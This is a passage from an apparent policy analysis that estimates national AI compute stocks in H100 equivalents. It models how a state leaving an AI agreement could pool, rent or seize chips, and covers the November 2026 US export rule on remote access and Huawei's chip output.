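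The count of Huawei's chips may instead be too high. They account for about 700,000 H100e in China, but that figure is based on paper specifications. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its main chip, the Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. ChinaTalk considers the real performance of the chips and their software an open question. If the chips delivered only half their specified performance, China would have about 350,000 fewer H100e.

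### Estimated stocks at the end of 2025

For China, the most complete count combines ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports (460,000 H100 equivalents, or H100e) and domestic chips (904,000) with Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips (660,000), for a total of about 2 million. The low ends of the three ranges add up to 1.2 million and the high ends to 3.3 million, though the three estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The comment doesn't specify the precision, but if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

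The table's figures for the United States and the rest of the world are the location shares from customs records multiplied by the world total of 20 million. The ranges are illustrative. They allow for a total up to a fifth higher or lower, roughly the uncertainty Epoch AI gives for Google's own chips, and for shares anywhere between the location and ownership figures. The customs shares also include some chips that arrived in 2026.

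These figures are for chips delivered, so the number running was lower, perhaps by a tenth if CoreWeave is typical. They also go out of date quickly, since at the recent rate of growth the world total would have doubled by autumn 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100e, as much as China's estimated stock nine months earlier.

| | Share by location | Share by ownership | Stock at end of 2025 (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
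|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 78% | 14.4 million | 11.5 to 18.7 million |
| China | about 10% | just over 5%, or about 10% with smuggled chips and smaller makers | 2.0 million | 1.2 to 3.3 million |
| Rest of the world | about 18% | up to about 12% | 3.6 million | 1.9 to 4.3 million |

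## Pooling private chips into one state training effort

At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100e, but no single developer could use more than a fraction of them. OpenAI, one of the largest users, had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts used much of the rest. The chips are also scattered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100e in 13 large US data centres, about 15% of all the chips delivered worldwide at the time.

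A government that left an agreement could therefore use only part of its national total. The pooling fraction is the share of a state's chips that it could put to one training effort within the period studied. An analyst can build it by multiplying five shares:

pooling fraction = legal reach × links × compatibility × release × readiness

Legal reach is the share of chips the government can commandeer or rent. Links is the share at sites that can train a model together, reduced by the efficiency lost in doing so. Compatibility is the share that can work on the same project. Release is the share the government is willing to take away from existing work. Readiness is the share engineers can reorganise before the period ends. Each share applies to the chips left after the previous step.

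### Legal reach

In the United States, the main tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* explains that Title I lets the government make companies accept its contracts and fulfil them first, and allocate scarce materials and services. The original Act also let the president requisition private property, though Schadlow describes this power in the past tense. Title III covers government purchases, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that Titles I and III would let the government obtain chips for a public cloud.

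Ordering a cloud company to serve the government first would be easier than taking its data centres. Business Today (2026), writing about a dispute over government access to Anthropic's models, noted that the Defense Production Act does not typically let the government seize companies and that using the Act can lead to litigation. The law firm Jones Walker calls the Act's allocation power largely untested since the Korean War. According to Lawfare, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so an analyst has to check whether it is still in force.

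Government orders to companies can work quickly. In March 2026 the Department of Energy ordered the oil company Sable to prioritise shipments through a Californian pipeline, and within days oil flowed for the first time in over a decade, the Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports. California sued, and Sable asked a federal court to confirm that the order overrode state law. But Sable evidently wanted to pump oil, and a cloud company told to drop its best customers would have more reason to fight the order.

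Paying for the chips avoids most of these problems. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is less than $50,000 per H100e a year, since the price also covers part of Colossus 2. Even at $50,000, renting 2.5 million H100e would cost $125 billion a year, about the same share of US GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Renting on that scale would push prices up.

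The Chinese government relies more on instructions to companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing told domestic technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. The state also sponsors data centres through its "East Data, West Compute" programme. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in China in 2023. Neither measure involved the state taking over chips a company was already using, so a Chinese legal reach near 100% is plausible but remains an assumption.

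### Training across distant sites

In a normal training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. They average their adjustments, update the model and start the next batch. Several data centres can divide a batch in the same way, but after every batch they have to exchange an update as large as the model.

Fast, dedicated fibre makes it feasible to train one model across many data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt run at 23 US sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and exchanging the update for a model of 72 trillion parameters would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if every chip stood idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. Each link would need 30 times the capacity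 of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. For a state in a hurry, the obstacle is the time needed to lay the fibre and get permits in many US states.

Sites with ordinary connections can synchronise less often. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before merging it with the others, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. The copies drift apart between merges, so the merged model is somewhat worse than one trained in a single place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the loss from using eight sites instead of one at the equivalent of a 1.5-fold cut in compute, and extrapolates to a sixfold cut at 10,000 sites. On the same trend, 23 sites would lose the equivalent of about a 1.8-fold cut. *Can Model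 Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats poorer merging as the tradeoff for using less bandwidth.

Google had more encouraging results in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which each group of chips carries on without waiting for the others. In simulations where each chip failed once a year, 2.4 million chips in one synchronised cluster spent only 40% of their time on useful work, because some chip was nearly always failing. Dividing the same chips into 16 groups raised the figure to 86%. A very large national pool might therefore run more efficiently as several groups than as one cluster.

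*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a real model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Average benchmark accuracy in the real tests was 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. A loss like the 1.5-fold one is still possible, since a large change in compute can move a benchmark score only slightly. The experiments used thousands of chips, whereas a breakout would need hundreds of thousands or more.

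Nobody has publicly demonstrated a frontier run over slow links. The largest runs over the public internet that Epoch AI found in 2025 took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4. With better links, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The infrastructure vendor Introl describes a Chinese test network that joins 40 cities and reportedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for that figure.

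Much of a training effort doesn't need fast links between sites. Experiments can run separately at different sites. Together with other preparatory work, they use more compute than the final run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and improves based on how its answers score, is also easy to split across sites. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers, used more than 800 of them to generate answers for its INTELLECT-2 model. They supplied four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

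### Horinger and Colossus 2

The smaller a state's sites are, the more of them it has to combine. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which it called the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Chinese site 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, while *Colossus 2* gives the Memphis site 1.11 million H100 equivalents and 946 megawatts. Horinger's share of the power is higher, at 18%, mainly because Huawei's chips do less work per watt.

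At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in about 17 days, while Horinger would need nearly eight months. Matching Colossus 2 would take 14 sites the size of Horinger if no compute were lost by linking them. If they used DiLoCo and lost compute at the rate Epoch AI gives, it would take about 26 sites with a combined total of some 2.1 million H100e, roughly China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025. Dedicated fibre would reduce the number towards 14, and China may have larger sites that outsiders have not found.

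Building bigger sites is slow. Colossus 2 reached its present capacity less than 16 months after crews began clearing the land, while Horinger took almost three years to reach a much smaller capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, only 8% of what it expects Colossus 2 to have a year earlier.

### Compatibility, release and readiness

Douillard and colleagues also tested compatibility by training a small model on two generations of Google's chips at once. The slowest group of chips ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% variation in speed. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others, and 100% of the time when the groups did not wait and the system allowed a short grace period for late updates. Benchmark results were similar in both cases. Combining Google's chips with Nvidia's or Amazon's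 would be harder because each company has its own underlying software.

Nearly half of China's estimated stock is domestic chips, so a Chinese project limited to Nvidia chips would lose that share of the national total at this step. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the domestic chips' software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to use them to serve users and has no current plans to train on them.

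Releasing chips from their current uses is mainly a political choice. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 Meta used perhaps half of its own for recommendation systems. Taking those chips would cost the companies revenue and interrupt services people use every day. A government could start with the chips that AI developers use for research, which would delay their next models but not disrupt service to current customers.

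How ready a state is to pool chips depends on how much time it has. Handing over a whole data centre, as with Colossus 1, requires no construction, but staff still have to move data, install software and test it. Large projects also have steps that extra chips cannot shorten. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, point out that developers do a series of trial runs before a very large training run, which may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and work than expected.

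### A worked example

The table applies the five steps to the 14.4 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025, with a one-year horizon. The values are illustrative. For links, the central value assumes that 90% of chips can join and that they incur the 1.5-fold loss from using eight sites. The low value counts only the large sites, which held about a quarter of the US stock. The last two columns show the pool when one step takes its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

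| Step | Low | Central | High | Pool at low value (H100e) | Pool at high value (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| Links | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 million | 3.7 million |
| Compatibility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 million | 2.8 million |
| Release | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 million | 4.0 million |
| Readiness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 million | 3.1 million |

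The central values multiply to 0.17, which gives a pool of 2.5 million H100e. At 30% utilisation, that pool would take 77 days to complete a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's, while the full national stock would take 13 days. The release step changes the result most, by a factor of four, and the links step changes it nearly as much. The pool would be 90,000 H100e if every step took its low value and 9.3 million if every step took its high value.

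The central result is probably too low. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably had 1 million or more, so combining just those two companies' chips would produce a slightly larger pool. The estimate multiplies averages for five tests, but a chip that passes one test is more likely to pass the next, because chips in the largest sites tend to be new and AI developers already use many of them. An analyst with site-level data should instead count the chips that pass all five tests.

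Berg and Ho are much more optimistic. They estimate that consolidation alone would give a US national project four to five times the compute of the largest existing project, whereas 2.5 million H100e is only about one and a half times what OpenAI had. With added investment on the scale of the Apollo programme, they project 27 million H100e and a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. Their chip count looks low, because the US stock would have passed 27 million by the end of July 2026 if it kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock did in 2025. However, their assumption that one project could use nearly all the chips looks too optimistic. It is more reasonable for new chips, which a government can direct to the project before anyone else starts using them.

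### Whether other states would notice

An open breakout would be hard to miss because users would see outages, rationing or sudden price rises, probably within days. Taking 2.5 million H100e from existing users would remove more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, when customers have little to spare. The hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

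A government that wanted secrecy would start with chips that outsiders would not miss, such as those in research clusters or newly delivered ones. The covert Chinese project imagined in the Plan A discussion would have 0.5% of the world's compute, which was about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, a little more than Horinger has now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one way to monitor a future agreement. Epoch AI used such images to judge that Horinger's buildings were operating, based on moving cooling fans and parked cars. The images would probably look the same if Huawei switched the chips from serving customers to training a model.

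Spreading training across several sites would not necessarily hide it. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argued that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models this way, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make tracking harder. Estimates for a secret project therefore need a separate pooling fraction. If the government in the worked example risked using only 5% of the chips that passed the earlier steps, its pool would fall from 2.5 million H100e to about 250,000. The real figure would be lower, because a state avoiding attention can't issue public orders to cloud companies or lay new fibre between their data centres.

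## Discounting rented and foreign-controlled chips

The estimate of 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million more. Counting the rented chips in full would overstate China's breakout capacity, because a foreign company or government could end the rentals soon after an agreement failed. But Chinese developers could use the chips until then, so analysts can apply a control discount instead of leaving them out. This discount reduces the count of any chips that another state or a foreign company could cut off.

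### Who can cut off a chip

To set the discount, an analyst needs to know where a chip is, who owns it, who operates it, and which state controls the supply of its hardware and software. These often involve different countries, as with ByteDance's rented cluster in Johor. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), US rules, since rescinded, allowed for separate companies at a single site to own the data centre, own the chips, guard the building, secure the software and use the computing power.

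The operator can act fastest, because it can close the customer's account within hours. The host government can cut the power or send in the police. The state that supplies the chips has less direct power over machines already installed, unless the manufacturer has built in a way to disable them. That state can still withhold spare parts and updates, and give orders to operators based in its territory. The speeds below are rough judgements, which nobody has tested in a breakout.

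| Arrangement | Who could cut off the user | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made chips that a domestic company owns and runs at home | The supplier's government, by stopping parts and updates | Months to years |
| Chips at home that a foreign cloud company runs remotely | The operator, or its government | Hours to days |
| Chips rented abroad from a company based in a rival state | The operator, or the rival government | Hours to weeks |
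| Chips rented abroad from a company in a third country | The operator, the host government, or a rival government that threatens to stop chip supplies | Days to months |
| Chips that a domestic company owns in a data centre abroad | The host government or the data centre's owner | Days to weeks |

The chips smuggled into China belong in the top row, since no foreign operator stands between them and their users.

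### Calculating the discount

For each block of chips under the same arrangement, the calculation is

usable chips = chips × probability that access survives the start of the breakout × share of the period before cut-off

Suppose that Chinese companies rent a million H100e abroad when China openly leaves an agreement. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the providers don't cut them off at once, in which case access lasts two weeks. Over one month, the rented chips are worth 1,000,000 × 0.8 × 14/30, or about 373,000 H100e, which would add 19% to the 2 million chips in China. Over one year, they are worth 1,000,000 × 0.8 × 14/365, or about 31,000 H100e, which would add only 1.5%.

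All the figures in the example are illustrative, and the time to cut-off matters most. The table keeps the 80% and changes that time.

| Time until cut-off | Value over one month (H100e) | Value over one year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 373,000 | 31,000 |
| 90 days | 800,000 | 197,000 |
| Six months | 800,000 | 400,000 |

Rented chips do the same total work before cut-off whichever time horizon the analyst chooses. In the two-week case, a million chips at 30% utilisation would do about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP on average, more than half of the estimated training run for Grok 4. That is small compared with what a state's domestic chips can do in a year. Rented chips therefore matter most to a state already within a few weeks of its target.

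The average of 373,000 chips also obscures the risk of losing most of them at once. A single order from Washington could reach every US operator on the same day, so China would probably either keep most of the million chips for a while or lose most of them immediately. Over one month, it would have the equivalent of either 467,000 chips or none, and an analyst should report both results alongside the average.

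Work done before the cut-off is useful only if the state can take it home. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they could move the latest copy to a domestic site and continue there. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, which a ten-gigabit connection can carry in under half an hour. The full data needed to resume training would be several times larger but could still be moved in hours. A company would also keep any models it trained on rented chips before the agreement failed, which improves the state's starting point even if the chips themselves contribute nothing to the breakout.

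The pooling fraction still applies to chips abroad, but without its legal-reach step, because the control discount already accounts for limits on legal reach.

Keeping a breakout secret delays the cut-off by however long detection takes, but a breakout on rented chips is hard to hide. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that cloud providers have the technical ability to monitor what customers run, though they generally say they don't. US law also lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from US cloud providers.

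### When a host government seizes the chips

A government can also gain chips in a breakout by seizing foreign-owned machines on its territory, such as those that US companies run in Europe and the Gulf. A longer horizon makes these chips worth more, because the state loses time using them at the beginning instead of at the end.

The operator would probably see the seizure coming or notice it within minutes. It could close accounts, erase software and withdraw its engineers. The processors would still work, but the government's own staff would have to reinstall the software, reconfigure the network and learn how to run the site.

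Suppose a state seizes 100,000 H100e, has a 70% chance of getting them running, and needs two months to do so. Over one month, the chips would be worth nothing. Over a year, the state could use them for ten months, so they would be worth about 58,000 H100e. If a tenth of the chips broke down each year and the state could not replace them, the average loss over the year would be about 5%, and the total would fall to about 55,000. A lack of spare parts would therefore matter little at first but more over several years. Losing software updates would also do little harm in the first year, because the existing software would keep working.

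Remote disabling would matter far more. If each chip needed regular permission from its manufacturer to keep running, and the state had only a 10% chance of bypassing this requirement, the 100,000 chips would be worth about 8,000 chips over the year. An analyst therefore has to find out whether a chip model has such a lock, and should not assume that an operator who can lock out users can also make the hardware unusable.

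A state that seized foreign-controlled chips would also lose its future supplies. If world computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the state received no new chips, its share of the world total would halve in about nine months. A government expecting a short, decisive breakout might accept that loss, but one expecting a race lasting several years would have good reason not to seize the chips.

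### What Chinese companies use abroad

Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200 chips, a type of Blackwell. ByteDance reportedly planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

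The table converts the three deals using TPP, on which a B200 scores about 2.3 times as high as an H100. It assumes all of INF Tech's chips are B200s. The last column shows how long each deal's chips would take to repeat Grok 4's estimated training run at 30% utilisation.

| Renter | Chips | H100e | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 5,200 | 10 years |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 34,000 | 19 months |
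| ByteDance (planned) | 36,000 | 82,000 | 8 months |

Tan describes INF Tech's cluster as large enough to adapt a frontier model but far too small to train a new one, and the ten-year figure supports this. By contrast, ByteDance's planned cluster would have about as much computing power as Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

The three deals add up to about 121,000 H100e, but the total for all Chinese companies is much harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power left 16 million, subtracting the chips that leading US developers use left about 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million. The lower limit comes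 from press reports of Chinese companies renting chips.

The upper limit of 9 million is 13 times the lower one, but it counts every chip available to rent, so Chinese companies could reach it only by displacing all the other customers. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. Cloud companies don't publish the number, so public data can't settle the question, and as far as King knows, they don't give it to the US government either.

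A ChinaTalk analyst provides a separate check, estimating that China's AI companies appear to need 2.8 million H100e of compute. A colleague independently reached almost the same total by adding up supply, including the rented million. The analyst warns that the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. The match also depends on how many chips smugglers have moved. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure, China's own stock would be 2 million, and meeting the estimated demand would take only about 800,000 rented chips.

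A range of 670,000 to 1 million H100e therefore seems reasonable for the start of 2026, though the true figure could be much higher. This would add between a third and a half to China's domestic compute. King puts the increase at over 60%, which implies a domestic stock of at most about 1.1 million H100e, little more than half the estimate used here.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, renting was the easy way around US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies also covered their foreign subsidiaries. But in practice, these companies could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. According to Tan, customers, many of them Chinese, had reserved much of the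 new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts lasting five to seven years.

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are based in, or have a parent company in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s would exceed the limit.

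That limit is low compared with what a breakout would need. A cluster just above it would take about 70 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and INF Tech's Indonesian cluster is already nearly seven times as large. A company could in principle rent just under the limit at many sites, but it would need more than 100 sites to match ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined total of any data centres linked into a single pool, including over digital connections, and advises operators to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

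The rule also covers chips exported long ago. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence if a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the limit. It gives data centres that already did so 90 days from 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That period ends on 17 February 2027. If Washington gave the same notice in a breakout, Chinese companies could use the chips for all of a month-long effort and about a quarter of a year-long one, as in the 90-day row of the earlier table. The threat of losing future chips would also have less effect on an operator outside the United States that didn't plan to buy more.

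BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule could cut Chinese rentals sharply or hardly at all. Several exemptions also limit its reach:

- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or social media posts, doesn't need a licence. Companies have to file a report to use this exemption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
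- The rule introduces a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the transactions.
- Data centres inside the United States fall outside the rule, because chips that stay in the country are not exports.

The exemption for US data centres could push Chinese customers towards US sites. Tan thinks they have preferred other countries because Washington can more easily collect intelligence at home. Moving to the United States would make their rented chips easier for the US government to monitor and to cut off in a crisis, which would justify a larger discount for the same number of chips.

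Lawyers have questioned the rule's legal basis. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a major exception to that advice and an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS also claims that its 2023 controls already covered data centres where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 controls, as it now interprets them, to report themselves.

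Others have criticised how the rule came about. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new official term for AI.) Neither objection affects whether the rule would work, but a rule with weak support inside the government may be easier to reverse.

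China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Tan had warned in May that cloud controls could provoke retaliation, citing China's sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025. Tan also explained that a government might prefer to wait because it can cut off China's rented computing only once, and doing so early would give up a threat it could use later and encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips.

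The effect on breakout depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace the rented chips. If they lose a million rented H100e and can't replace them, they have less compute both before and after an agreement fails. If they replace them with chips in China, the control discount no longer applies and their breakout capacity over a year rises. In the two-week example, the million rented H100e count as only 31,000 over a year, so as few as 31,000 additional H100e in China would make up for losing them.

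The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Its new restrictions on chip shipments may cover more than the five countries that BIS singled out, since Holland & Knight's account of 1 December adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access to computing power. BIS could then regulate rentals from data centres inside the United States as well as abroad, require cloud companies to check who their customers are, and fine or prosecute those that broke the rules. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to regulate remote access. That support may help companies that challenge the November rule in court.

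The Act would also affect how fast the United States could respond to a breakout. An operator can technically close an account within hours, but Tan points out that BIS has few tools for restricting access to chips on US soil. Without the Act, the government would probably have to rely on emergency powers or on cloud companies' willingness to drop customers who may be paying them billions of dollars. If rules under the Act were already in place, the government could revoke a licence.

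An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026, but the bill was still awaiting passage when BIS issued its rule in November. If it has not become law when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and win another House vote. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

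## Projecting new chips from domestic factories and imports

A state that loses its rented chips can try to replace them with new ones, from its own factories or from abroad. New chips add little over a month or two, but over several years, at recent rates of growth, they matter more than the chips already installed. China is the hardest case to project because it is trying to build the whole supply chain at home while foreign governments restrict its access to chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips.

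### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with the HBM that feeds them data. A chip factory prints many logic dies on a wafer and cuts them apart. A memory maker stacks thin memory dies to form HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring.

Some output fails at every stage, and large dies fail most often. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so the share of working dies is about e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 model, the Ascend 910C,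 and cut them to about 400 in the Ascend 950. At the phone chip's defect rate, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%.

A finished chip needs all its parts, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another:

chips per year = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

An early-2026 estimate applied this rule to the Ascend 910C, which needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and assumed that 70% of packages would work. About 9.4 million dies would be enough for 3.3 million chips, but 7 million HBM stacks would be enough for only about 600,000, and 2 million stacks for about 175,000. On those figures, more logic dies would not have increased output because memory was the limit.

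SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also found plenty of logic capacity. It put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline, Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000 of those wafers a month.

### Huawei's output in 2026

By September 2026 Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year, two and a half times the early estimate's higher figure. Epoch matched each chip model to a source of memory. The last column below is calculated from Epoch's figures, counting an Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

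| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, similar to that in phones | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The early estimate's upper figure for HBM was close. With a 70% packaging yield, the 910Cs and 950DTs in the table would use about 6.7 million stacks, just under the 7 million it allowed for. The estimate failed because it assumed Huawei would keep making the same chip. Half of the 2026 chips use no standard HBM, and the 950DT needs four stacks instead of eight. A bottleneck estimate therefore depends on its assumption about the design, which a company short of one part has good reason to change.

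The change left the 950PR with slower memory, which moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer. Chinese companies bought their stockpile of foreign HBM before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Without foreign HBM, the table's total would fall from 880,000 H100e to about 500,000.

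Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e, which is more than the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the edge of the uncertainty range. They would still add more than 40% to China's estimated stock of 2 million H100e, if the chips perform as specified. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after engineers sent by Huawei could not complete a run.

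### Chinese memory and the shift to chip performance

Epoch AI estimates how much chip production Huawei could sustain using only Chinese HBM. It relies on forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it, and adds a small contribution from another maker, XMC. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, this delay and counting wafer capacity only when it comes into use cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

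On these assumptions Huawei would make about a million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Its share would stay at around 1% or less through 2028, though the reason for the gap would change. Multiplying Nvidia's advantage in memory supply by its advantage in what each gigabyte of memory supports gives its total advantage:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
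|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

As CXMT expands, the memory shortage shrinks and the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes the larger problem. US and allied controls on lithography machines keep SMIC from matching the density of the chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030. Huawei hopes to close the gap by stacking logic dies vertically, but its first Ascend chip built that way is due in 2030, and Nvidia plans something similar for 2028.

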